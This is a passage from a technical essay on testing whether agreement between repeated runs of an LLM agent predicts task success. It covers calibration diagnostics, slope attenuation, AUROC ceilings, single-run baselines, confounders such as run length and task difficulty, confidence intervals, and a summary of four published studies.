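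The forecasters' test begins with a reliability diagram, which here plots accuracy against the agreement share and has only two points. At an agreement share of 0.67, the most common answer is correct 55% of the time, and at a share of 1, it is correct 65% of the time. Both points lie below the diagonal, so the agreement share overstates the chance that the answer is correct.

Next, the analyst fits a straight line through the individual questions, scoring each as 1 if the commonest answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. With only two agreement shares, the slope is the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in share:

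$$\frac{0.65-0.55}{1-0.67}\approx 0.3.$$

A slope of 0 would mean that agreement says nothing about accuracy.

The third step is to compute the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues use it, subtracted from 1, to rate the confidence that agents state. It mixes calibration with discrimination, but it splits into three parts:

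$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Here $f_k$ is a forecast probability, $w_k$ is the share of questions that receive it, $o_k$ is the accuracy on those questions, and $\bar{o}$ is the accuracy on all questions. The calibration term measures the distance from the diagonal and should be small. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between the groups and should be large. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

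The last step is to compare these results with those of a perfect ensemble of the same size. Repeating the calculation with the held-out run in place of the correct answer gives this comparison, because the held-out run is exchangeable with the other three. The second column of the table below shows the results. If the correct answer were also exchangeable with those three runs, the last two columns would match, apart from chance.

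| | Correct answer | Held-out run |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| Resolution | 0.0025 | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.306 | 0.222 |

When all three runs agree, the forecast is 100% and the accuracy is 65%, a gap of 35 percentage points. A perfect ensemble of three would still have a gap of 20 points. The other 15 points arise because the agent's runs resemble each other more than they resemble the truth, and extra runs wouldn't remove those 15 points.

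Used as a probability, the raw agreement share gets a Brier score of 0.306 here, which is worse than the 0.24 from always predicting the average accuracy of 60%. Replacing the two agreement levels with their groups' actual accuracies, 55% and 65%, would remove the calibration term, but the score would improve only to 0.2375 because the groups' accuracies differ by just 10 percentage points.

With real data, it is better to hold out each run in turn and average the results. Spaeth and Roberts do this with weather ensembles, treating one member at a time as the truth.

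### Slope attenuation

Even a perfect ensemble of three gives a slope of 0.6 because agreement is partly luck. Three runs will sometimes agree on a question where the agent's answers vary from run to run, and a fourth run will then often differ. Three runs will also sometimes split on a question that the agent nearly always answers the same way. Grouping questions by observed agreement therefore mixes these two kinds of question, which moves each group's results towards the average.

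Spaeth and Roberts treat this as a case of a general statistical problem, in which noise in a predictor flattens the line fitted to it. For each forecast, let $\pi$ be the probability that an infinitely large ensemble would give to some event, and let $p$ be the share of the $m$ actual members in which the event occurs. Then $p=\pi+\varepsilon_\pi$, where $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the noise from having only $m$ members. If the ensemble is perfect, the expected slope of outcomes against $p$ is

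$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_\pi)}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_\pi)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

The variances are taken over all forecasts. The formula for the spread-error plot has the same form. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an infinitely large ensemble and $s^2=\sigma^2+\varepsilon_\sigma$ is the variance of the actual members, then

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_\sigma)}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_\sigma)}{\mathrm{Var}(s^2)}.$$

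Both slopes fall if the ensemble is small or the cases are similar, because noise then makes up more of the variation.

Nobody knows $\pi$ or $\sigma^2$ for a real forecast, but the members themselves reveal how large the noise is. For probabilities, Spaeth and Roberts estimate its variance as the average of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m-1}$$

over all forecasts. For spread, they average

$$\frac{m}{(m-2)(m-3)}\,q-\frac{m^2-3}{m(m-2)(m-3)}\,(s^2)^2,$$

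where $q$ is the average fourth power of the members' distances from their mean. This requires at least four members, so an analyst who wants to correct a spread-error plot of partial scores needs at least four runs per task.

The formula for probabilities works for graded runs, where the event is "success". It doesn't directly work for the most common answer, because the analyst picks that answer after seeing the runs. The analyst can avoid this problem by holding out a run, so that it plays no part in the choice.

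The effect can be very large. Spaeth and Roberts examined ten-member forecasts of the average temperature four weeks ahead, with temperatures divided into three ranges that are equally likely in the long run. For the middle range, the slope of observed frequency against forecast probability was only 0.128. The expected slope for a perfect ten-member ensemble was also 0.128, so the low value is not evidence that the forecasts were badly unreliable, although most people would read it that way. For the warmest range, the observed slope was 0.592 and the expected slope was 0.586.

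They also compared 10 members with 100 on a smaller set of forecasts for the middle range. With 10 members, 90% of the forecast probabilities lay between 10% and 60%, but the observed frequencies at those two extremes were only 27% and 34%. With 100 members, the forecasts covered a narrower range, from 19% to 41%, but the observed frequencies were further apart, at 23% and 36%, so most of the variation in the 10-member forecasts was noise.

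The correction changes the expected slope without altering the forecasts. An observed slope that matches the expected one is consistent with a perfect ensemble but does not rule out other faults. Small ensembles also make a faulty signal harder to detect, because attenuation brings the slopes of good and faulty signals closer together.

### The expected slope for graded runs

A worked example shows how much attenuation to expect with a few runs per task. It assumes that the tasks' true success rates follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Beta(1,1) makes every success rate equally likely. Beta(2,2) makes rates near 50% the most likely, while Beta(½,½) concentrates them near 0% and 100%. According to Spaeth and Roberts, Richardson used the same family in 2001 to study how small ensembles flatten reliability diagrams.

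For a Beta distribution,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\rho)=\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]=\frac{ab}{(a+b)(a+b+1)}.$$

The second quantity is $a+b$ times the first. A single run has variance $\rho(1-\rho)$, so the share of successes in $m$ runs has an average noise variance of $\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]/m$, which equals $(a+b)\mathrm{Var}(\rho)/m$. Putting this into the formula for probabilities gives

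$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\rho)}{\mathrm{Var}(\rho)+\frac{a+b}{m}\mathrm{Var}(\rho)}=\frac{m}{m+a+b}.$$

With uniform rates, the slope is 3/5, or 0.6, for three runs and 8/10, or 0.8, for eight.

| Successes in three runs | Forecast for the next run | How often the next run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |

The estimator gives this same slope without using the next run. The four rows are equally common, so $p(1-p)$ averages 1/9, and dividing by $m-1=2$ gives a noise variance of 1/18. The variance of the forecasts is 5/36, so the expected slope is $1-(1/18)/(5/36)=0.6$.

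The last column also shows how to improve the forecast. After $k$ successes in $m$ runs, the best prediction is $(k+a)/(m+a+b)$. If success rates are uniformly distributed, $a = b = 1$, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent that succeeds in three out of three runs then gets a forecast of 80% instead of 100%.

Real success rates may not be uniform. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how much they vary, using the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. This is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

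$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\rho)}{\mathrm{Var}(\rho)+\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}.$$

Substituting it into the slope formula gives a version that doesn't need the Beta distribution:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{m\times\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\times\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

Rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an ICC of 1/3. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two now-dated models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. The ICC ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. With three runs per question, a perfect ensemble would have slopes of about 0.57 and 0.91, respectively. A slope of 0.6 would be about as good as possible for GPT-4o on the hardest level but would suggest a problem with the ensemble for GPT-5 on the easiest.

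The ICC estimate can be too high when there are few runs per question. With only two runs per question, the estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest level was 0.43 instead of 0.30, because chance differences between questions looked like real ones. An analyst who used 0.43 would expect too steep a slope and might reject a perfect ensemble.

### The ceiling on AUROC

Like the spread-error correlation, AUROC has a ceiling even for perfect forecasts. The ceiling was 0.80 in the earlier example of an agent with success rates of 80% and 20%.

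To find the ceiling for other success rates, pick two tasks at random, rank them by their true rates and run each once. Let $h$ be the higher of the two success rates and $l$ the lower. The chance that the task with the higher rate succeeds and the other fails is $h(1-l)$, and in that case the ranking is right. The chance of the reverse is $l(1-h)$, and in that case the ranking is wrong. The first chance exceeds the second by $h-l$. Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the two chances add up to $2\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average success rate. The AUROC is the first chance as a share of this total, which works out as

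$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{\mathbb{E}[h-l]}{4\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

If success rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, $\mu$ is ½ and two random rates differ by ⅓ on average, so perfect knowledge of the rates gives an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. If they follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, the average difference is 9/35 and the AUROC falls to 0.76.

In practice the analyst has only a few graded runs per task. The same formula works if the predictions $(k+a)/(m+a+b)$ take the place of the true rates. With uniform rates, every number of successes from 0 to $m$ is equally likely, and two predictions differ by $m/(3(m+1))$ on average. Therefore

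$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{m}{3(m+1)},$$

which is 0.75 for three graded runs and 0.80 for eight. The table adds the corresponding figures for the other two distributions.

| Distribution of success rates | Slope, 3 runs | Slope, 8 runs | AUROC, 3 runs | AUROC, 8 runs | AUROC, perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½,½), mostly near 0 or 100% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Uniform | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
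| Beta(2,2), mostly near 50% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any agent, but simulations of medical risk scores in *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) support the calculation. Van Dalen gave each of 100,000 simulated patients a risk between 0 and 100%, then generated the patient's outcome with exactly that probability. Using these true risks as scores gave an AUROC of 0.83 when the risks were uniformly distributed, 0.67 when they followed a bell curve around 50%, and 0.93 when they clustered at the two extremes.

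Agents' success rates seem to be closer to 0% or 100%. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) analysed two models that had each attempted 500 tasks ten times. Only 41% of tasks for one model and 35% for the other had both successes and failures, compared with the 82% expected if success rates were uniformly distributed. The ceiling for these models is therefore probably well above 0.83. Across the data they studied, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate reached an AUROC of up to 0.945.

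A predictor of this kind needs success rates estimated from different runs than the ones it is scored on. If every task had a true success rate of 50%, knowing the task would not help predict whether a run succeeds. But an analyst who estimated each task's rate from ten runs and scored the prediction on those same ten would get an AUROC of about 0.68, because each estimate includes the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

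Grading errors lower the maximum score any signal can reach, as Bouchard and Chauhan point out. If half the runs succeed and the grader gets 5% of them wrong at random, even a signal that always matches the true outcome will have an AUROC of only 0.95.

Agreement without grades has a limit of its own on multiple-choice questions, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) calculates it by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses. If the model knows a share $K$ of the answers, guesses the rest correctly with probability $c$, and has an overall accuracy of $a$, then

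$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{K}{a}+\frac12\,\frac{(1-K)c}{a}.$$

At best, agreement ranks every answer the model knows above every wrong one. It can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so a lucky guess ranks above a wrong answer only half the time. With four options and 70% accuracy, the model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, which limits the score to 0.93. Measured scores were below the limit in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The limit matters less for most agent tasks, because an agent is unlikely to fix a bug or rebook a flight by guessing.

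### Signals that read the run

The ceiling from success rates applies to any forecast that gives every run of a task the same score. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two coding tasks from Django, each attempted ten times. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives all ten runs the same score.

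A signal that depends on what happened in a particular run can do better. Suppose success rates are uniform, and a monitor notices half of all failures, such as the run that changed the shirt instead of the jacket. It never flags a successful run, and it ranks the remaining runs by the task's success rate. The flagged failures always rank below the successes, and the others do so 83% of the time, so the AUROC is

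$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.83\approx 0.92.$$

Van Dalen argues that a risk score must be inaccurate if its AUROC exceeds the value for perfect probabilities. This is true only if the score adds no information about the individual. A second blood test can show which of two patients with the same initial risk is ill, and a monitor can use step 3 to detect which of two runs has gone wrong.

Success rates for restarts from a checkpoint also reflect what the run has already done. In the earlier coding example, no restart from after the misleading search at step 6 succeeded. As a run goes on, its chance of success tends to move towards 0 or 1, and it is one or the other at the end. The rates therefore spread out, which raises the ceiling. This can't be measured with new runs from the beginning, because they don't include the current run's earlier steps.

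A high AUROC over many tasks doesn't prove that a signal contains any information from the run itself. For example, Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence that agents stated at their final step. This is above the ceiling for uniformly distributed success rates but below the ceiling for rates that follow Beta(½,½). To show that a signal contains information from the run, researchers have to compare its AUROC with the ceiling for the same agent and benchmark, or test it on successes and failures of the same task, where success rates alone give an AUROC of 0.5.

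### What researchers have tried on agents

No published study appears to have applied the whole test, including the correction for the number of runs, to complete agent runs, but several have done parts of it.

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) comes closest to the first step. It plots the accuracy of panels of AI agents against the share of votes for their most popular answer, and treats points above the diagonal as underconfident and those below as overconfident. The panels answer benchmark questions, so the plots don't cover agreement over long runs with tools. The diagonal is also a demanding standard for a small panel, because even a perfect one would depart from it.

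Bouchard and Chauhan measured the calibration error of agreement between complete runs, but warned that raw agreement rates are not calibrated probabilities of success. Because they mixed temperatures, their results also can't be compared with the expected slope. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the ICC to calculate how reliable an average over several runs is, but does so to compare agent configurations, not to predict failures.

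*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared spread with error in ensembles of five neural networks that predict how a robot will move. On 20 independent sequences, the average error one step ahead was 3.8 times the spread. For a calibrated ensemble whose errors follow a bell curve, it would be 0.8 times the spread. The spread was almost five times too small even before errors could build up over many steps. These networks predict physical quantities, so the result doesn't show how well disagreement between language-model agents predicts success.

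Existing data would support much of the test on agents. For the two models with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, nine graded runs of each task could be used to make a forecast and the tenth to check it. Testing agreement among ungraded runs would take more work, because someone would have to decide which of the ten pieces of code count as the same answer.

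## Baselines, confounders and sample size

Measuring disagreement among four runs takes about four times as much compute as making one. Before making the extra runs, an analyst should check how well token probabilities, stated confidence, the number of steps or other signals from a single run predict failure.

To test whether disagreement between runs adds information to simpler signals such as run length, researchers can fit one predictor of the outcome from the simpler signals and a second that also uses disagreement, then compare the two on new tasks. This is better than checking whether disagreement beats each simpler signal separately, because if disagreement and run length pick out the same failures, the extra runs add nothing.

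### Signals from a single run

Suppose an action consists of $L$ tokens, and the model gave them probabilities $p_1$ to $p_L$ when it wrote them. Bouchard and Chauhan test the sequence probability and a version that corrects for length:

$$\mathrm{SP}=\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j,\qquad \mathrm{LNSP}=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j\Big)^{1/L}.$$

If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token action has a sequence probability of 0.77 and a fifty-token action has a sequence probability of 0.08. After correcting for length, both actions score 0.95.

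Entropy also takes account of the tokens the model didn't choose. Bouchard and Chauhan take the five most likely tokens at each position, rescale their probabilities $q_1$ to $q_5$ to add up to 1, and compute

$$c=1+\frac{\sum_k q_k\log q_k}{\log 5}.$$

The score $c$ is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all five are equally likely. If two tokens split the probability equally, it is 0.57. The step's confidence is the average of $c$ over the tokens in the action.

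All three scores cover only the tokens of the action, not the reasoning before it. The shop agent may already have decided to open the invoice module during its reasoning, so the scores could show almost no uncertainty about the command that opens it.

The other two signals come from the agent's assessment of its own run. For P(True), the model reads the transcript and answers "True" or "False" to whether the run succeeded, and the signal is the probability it assigns to "True". For stated confidence, the model guesses whether the run succeeded and writes the probability that its guess is right, so "No, 0.8" counts as a 20% chance of success. Bouchard and Chauhan cut the transcript at the agent's last action so that the model can't infer success from a customer's thanks.

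### Combining the steps

Token scores give one number per step, and an analyst needs one per run. Common choices are the first value, the last, the mean and the minimum. Here are two invented runs on the shop bug:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | First | Last | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Failure | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

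In the failed run, the agent's confidence was low at step 2, when it was choosing between the two modules, and high from then on. The successful run ranks higher only when runs are scored by their minimum confidence.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested these four rules with the three token scores on five mostly small models and four datasets. The datasets were 200 tasks from BFCL-v4, a tool-use benchmark, and the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, with 50, 114 and 114 tasks. Of the 240 resulting AUROC values, 91 were below 0.5. Many of these may be due to chance, because only 21 had 95% confidence intervals entirely below 0.5. That is still more than the about six expected if all the scores were unrelated to failure, and 15 of the 21 were on telecom.

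The rule for turning step scores into a single run score could matter more than the choice of score. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the mean sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.725, while the first step's sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.228. The intervals are about 0.58 to 0.88 and 0.13 to 0.33, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the first-step score reliably ranked runs backwards, an analyst could reverse the scale and use it. But for GPT-4o-mini on the same tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.61 without any reversal.

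A rule can also fail when the same model is used on another kind of task. With GPT-4o-mini, the minimum of the length-corrected score reached 0.72 on retail tasks but only 0.24 on telecom tasks. Discarding the telecom runs with the lowest scores would have left a worse set than discarding runs at random. Anyone using token probabilities therefore has to choose the rule on graded runs from the same model and kind of task, then test it on other runs.

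### SAUP and UProp

More elaborate methods try to account for how the uncertainty at one step affects the rest of the run. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to steps at which the run seems to be going badly:

$$U=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}.$$

Here $U_i$ is the uncertainty of step $i$, computed from token probabilities, and $W_i$ is its weight. Squaring gives more influence to the most uncertain steps. With all weights set to 1, uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.30 but give $U=0.46$.

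The weights depend on how far the run has drifted from the original question and how poorly each result fits the action that produced it. The learned version feeds both measures into a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from visible signs, to estimate whether the run is on course, somewhat off or badly off. Training the model requires people to label example steps.

On StrategyQA, a set of true/false questions that need several steps of reasoning, the version with learned weights reached an AUROC of 0.783 with Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.629 for the same formula without weights and 0.557 for a token score from the last step alone. The weights didn't help with GPT-4o on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, where the AUROC was 0.778 with them and 0.782 without.

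Bouchard and Chauhan adapted SAUP to τ²-bench. Their best version averaged 0.434, while the last step's sequence probability alone averaged 0.53. They had no hand-labelled steps and no separate record of the agent's reasoning, so the result is stronger evidence against their adaptation than against SAUP itself.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, start from a different weakness of step-by-step scores. Suppose the shop agent is equally likely to open either module at step 2 and always edits the one it opened at step 3. A measure that looks only at step 3 finds no uncertainty. Before the run, however, nobody could have predicted which module the agent would edit. UProp separates the two parts:

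$$H(Y_t)=\underbrace{H(Y_t\mid Y_{1:t-1})}_{\text{intrinsic}}+\underbrace{I(Y_t;Y_{1:t-1})}_{\text{inherited}}.$$

$Y_t$ is the action at step $t$, $H$ is entropy, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the earlier actions reduces uncertainty about this one. In the example, the intrinsic part is 0 bits and the inherited part is 1 bit.

Calculating the agent's uncertainty exactly would require covering every path it might have taken. Duan and colleagues instead sample ten candidate actions at each step and carry out one of them. If the other candidates differ a lot from the chosen action, more uncertainty carries over to later steps. They repeat this for ten runs and correct for the number of steps, because otherwise longer runs would accumulate more of this carried-over uncertainty.

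Across five now-dated models, UProp averaged an AUROC of 0.771 on tasks in a Linux system and 0.628 on StrategyQA. This is a modest gain over averaging the entropy of the same samples across steps, which gave 0.748 and 0.593. Both methods need about a hundred times as many model outputs as a single run. UProp is therefore an alternative to comparing complete runs, but it takes too much compute to be a lightweight baseline and more than comparing complete runs does.

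### Run length

Failed runs are usually longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on two versions of SWE-bench, depending on the version and the agent. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) finds the same pattern on three of four benchmarks, with BFCL as the exception.

Length is a surprisingly strong baseline. Bouchard and Chauhan ranked τ²-bench runs by their number of turns, treating shorter runs as more likely to succeed. This ranking has an average AUROC of 0.66 over the 15 combinations of model and domain, compared with 0.59 for P(True). The token scores average 0.62, even when the best score and rule were chosen for each combination with the results already known. On the airline tasks, the number of turns predicted success better than P(True) for all five models.

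τ²-bench automatically fails any run that doesn't end properly, such as one that reaches the step limit. A signal that detects only that an agent is running out of steps would therefore predict some failures without detecting a mistake.

Length can also affect other signals. For example, the minimum tends to be lower in a long run because there are more steps at which confidence could dip. GPT-4o-mini's failed runs were longer than its successful ones on retail (15.7 turns against 11.1) but shorter on telecom (14.1 against 16.1). This fits the minimum's good result on retail and bad result on telecom, but length can't be the whole explanation. MiniMax-M3's failed airline runs were also much longer than its successful ones, yet the minimum of its length-corrected score had an AUROC of only 0.39.

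An analyst can control for length by comparing runs of similar length or including length in the predictor. At a checkpoint, the final length is still unknown, so the equivalent baseline is the step number. Stated confidence did not consistently outperform this baseline in the experiments by Lin and colleagues.

### Task difficulty

Long runs may fail more often only because hard tasks take longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs.

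This comparison holds the task fixed but not the agent. Stronger agents may take more steps because they check their work more. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that spent more of their steps on checking tended to solve more tasks. To hold both the task and the agent fixed, an analyst needs repeated runs of one agent on one task.

Difficulty can confound a test of disagreement in the same way, because a hard task may make runs both disagree and fail. In an invented example, an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task 20 times each, and the signal is each run's average distance from the other runs of the same task.

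| Task | Distance | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| Easy | 0.3 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.6 | 1 | 9 |
| Hard | 0.8 | 1 | 9 |

The 40 runs give 400 pairs of one success and one failure. In 324 pairs, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, so the signal ranks them correctly. In 4 pairs, the success is on the hard task and the failure is on the easy one, so the signal ranks them incorrectly. The other 72 pairs are within a single task and score half on average, so the AUROC over all runs is (324 + 36)/400 = 0.90. But within either task, runs at the larger distance fail exactly as often as runs at the smaller one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

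The signal in this example is still useful for deciding which tasks to give to a person or which results to review first. These decisions don't depend on whether a run is likely to fail because of the task or because of something the agent did. But the signal should then be compared with simpler signs of difficulty, such as length or the agent's record on similar tasks. The signal doesn't help choose the best of several runs on one task, or decide whether a fresh attempt would do better than the current one.

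The most direct way to control for task difficulty is to compare each run only with other runs of the same task. This requires tasks with both successes and failures, so it leaves out tasks the agent always fails. It also can't test the overall spread of an ensemble, which has only one value per task. An analyst has to compare that spread across tasks of similar difficulty instead.

Sorting tasks by difficulty is hard, partly because human estimates can be wrong for agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that no agent solved, although each needed at most ten changed lines in one file and the benchmark's annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, divided tasks into three groups by how often agents solved them. No agent solved any task in the hardest group, so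 a signal's AUROC couldn't be calculated there, because it requires both successes and failures. Success rates from other agents are probably a better guide, because they don't use the outcomes that the signal is supposed to predict.

Banerjee and Raichura also show how much a within-task control can change a result. They measured how similar an agent's behaviour was across runs, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, similarity was 0.77 over all runs but 0.56 among repeated attempts at the same task. For an agent based on Llama 405B, the corresponding figures were 0.07 and 0.35. The control therefore narrowed the gap between the two agents from 0.70 to 0.21.

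### Grading errors

Random grading errors pull every signal's AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that a signal shares with the grader can raise it. If a judge model tends to pass runs that end with a confident summary, an uncertainty signal that is also lower for those runs will seem to predict failure better than it does.

Bouchard and Chauhan point out a risk of this kind in the retail tasks. GPT-4.1 helps decide whether the run succeeded on 40 of the 114 tasks, and one of the tested agents, GPT-4o-mini, comes from the same model family. If both models misread a conversation in the same way, GPT-4o-mini's assessment of its own run could agree with a wrong grade. An analyst can repeat the test without those 40 tasks, or have people regrade a random sample, and see whether the AUROC changes.

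### Confidence intervals

Analysts usually compute a confidence interval for an AUROC with the bootstrap. With 50 tasks, the analyst draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUROC from the tasks drawn. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The analyst must include all of a task's runs each time it is drawn, because runs of the same task tend to end in the same way, so they aren't independent.

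A standard formula shows how much this matters for an average success rate. With $n$ tasks, $m$ runs of each, and the intraclass correlation from the previous section, the runs are worth

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

independent ones. With 50 tasks, ten runs of each and an ICC of 0.5, the 500 runs are worth about 91. An analyst who treated them as 500 would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Even an unlimited number of runs on those 50 tasks would be worth only 100 independent ones, so adding tasks soon helps more than adding runs.

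AUROC compares successes with failures, so its precision also depends on how many runs have the rarer outcome. In Bouchard and Chauhan's study, the median interval extended 0.10 either side of the estimate when at least 20 runs had the rarer outcome, and 0.17 when fewer did. On the 50 airline tasks, four of the five models had fewer than 20 such runs. With an interval of 0.17 either side, a measured AUROC of 0.65 is compatible with anything from 0.48 to 0.82. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either side would require roughly 12 times as many tasks, or nearly 600.

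Fifty tasks can be enough to detect a strong signal, but they are usually too few to show which of two decent signals is better. A paired comparison helps because it calculates both AUROCs on the same resampled tasks and takes the difference. Bouchard and Chauhan used one to compare each model's best self-assessment signal with its best agreement signal on the airline tasks. The agreement signal had the higher AUROC for all five models, but the interval for the difference excluded zero only for Qwen3.5-9B.

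Small samples also make it risky to pick the best of many signals. If 12 worthless signals were independent and each had a confidence interval of ±0.10, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.58 on average. With intervals of ±0.17, it would be about 0.64. The token scores are correlated, which reduces this effect. Even so, their average AUROC of 0.62 on τ²-bench is weak evidence that they work, because it was calculated by picking the best combination each time.

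### Variation between repeated evaluations

Repeating an evaluation on the same tasks also changes the results. Bjarnason and colleagues evaluated 12 combinations of model, tools and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where Qwen3-32B with one set of tools scored between 19.8% and 25.2%.

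The standard deviation between evaluations was typically about 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

$$k=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

evaluations, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With $\sigma$ at 1.5, that means two evaluations of each agent for a 5-point difference, nine for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. On a benchmark with 50 similar tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points.

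The same luck affects a test of an uncertainty signal, because the outcomes the signal has to predict can change between attempts at the same task. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 53% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 16% on all five, so for about 37% of tasks the grade depended on which attempt the analyst used. A confidence interval computed by resampling tasks already includes this luck, and holding out each run in turn, as in the previous section, reduces its effect.

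## What agreement between complete runs has predicted

Four studies have compared an agent's complete runs with one another and checked whether agreement predicts success. All four found that it usually does, although how well depends on the agent, the task and what the researchers compared. Their results differ on whether agreement predicts success better than asking the agent how confident it is, which takes much less compute.

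### The four tests

Mehta gave four now-dated models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer combines facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each model ran as an agent that could search for articles, read them and submit an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times, for 8,000 runs in all. Mehta tried to predict whether the most common of a model's ten answers to a question was wrong.

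Bouchard and Chauhan used the five models and 478 tool-use tasks from the previous section. They compared one run at temperature 0 with three at 0.7 to predict whether the run at 0 succeeded.

Li and colleagues tested deep research, in which an agent searches the web for answers that are hard to find. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Five models made eight runs per question, with up to 80 tool calls per run. For two of the models, Qwen3.5-122B and GLM-4.7, the researchers calculated ten measures of agreement between runs and compared them with the confidence the agent stated at its last step.

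Ma and colleagues tested GraphACM, which compares the actions that different runs take in the same situation. Three models made ten runs on each of 502 tasks from ALFWorld, AppWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. A task counted as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded.

| Study | Average length of a run | Runs per task | Whose success | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, self-assessment |
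|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta, 200 questions | 4–5 steps | 10 | the most common answer | 0.62–0.78 | not tested |
| Mehta, 100 of the questions | 4–5 steps | 5 | the most common answer | 0.65–0.74 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | 10–23 turns on τ²-bench | 1 + 3 | the run at temperature 0 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Li and colleagues, two models | 14–32 steps | 8 | each run | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Ma and colleagues | 11–33 steps | 10 | at least half of the runs | 0.81 | 0.77 |

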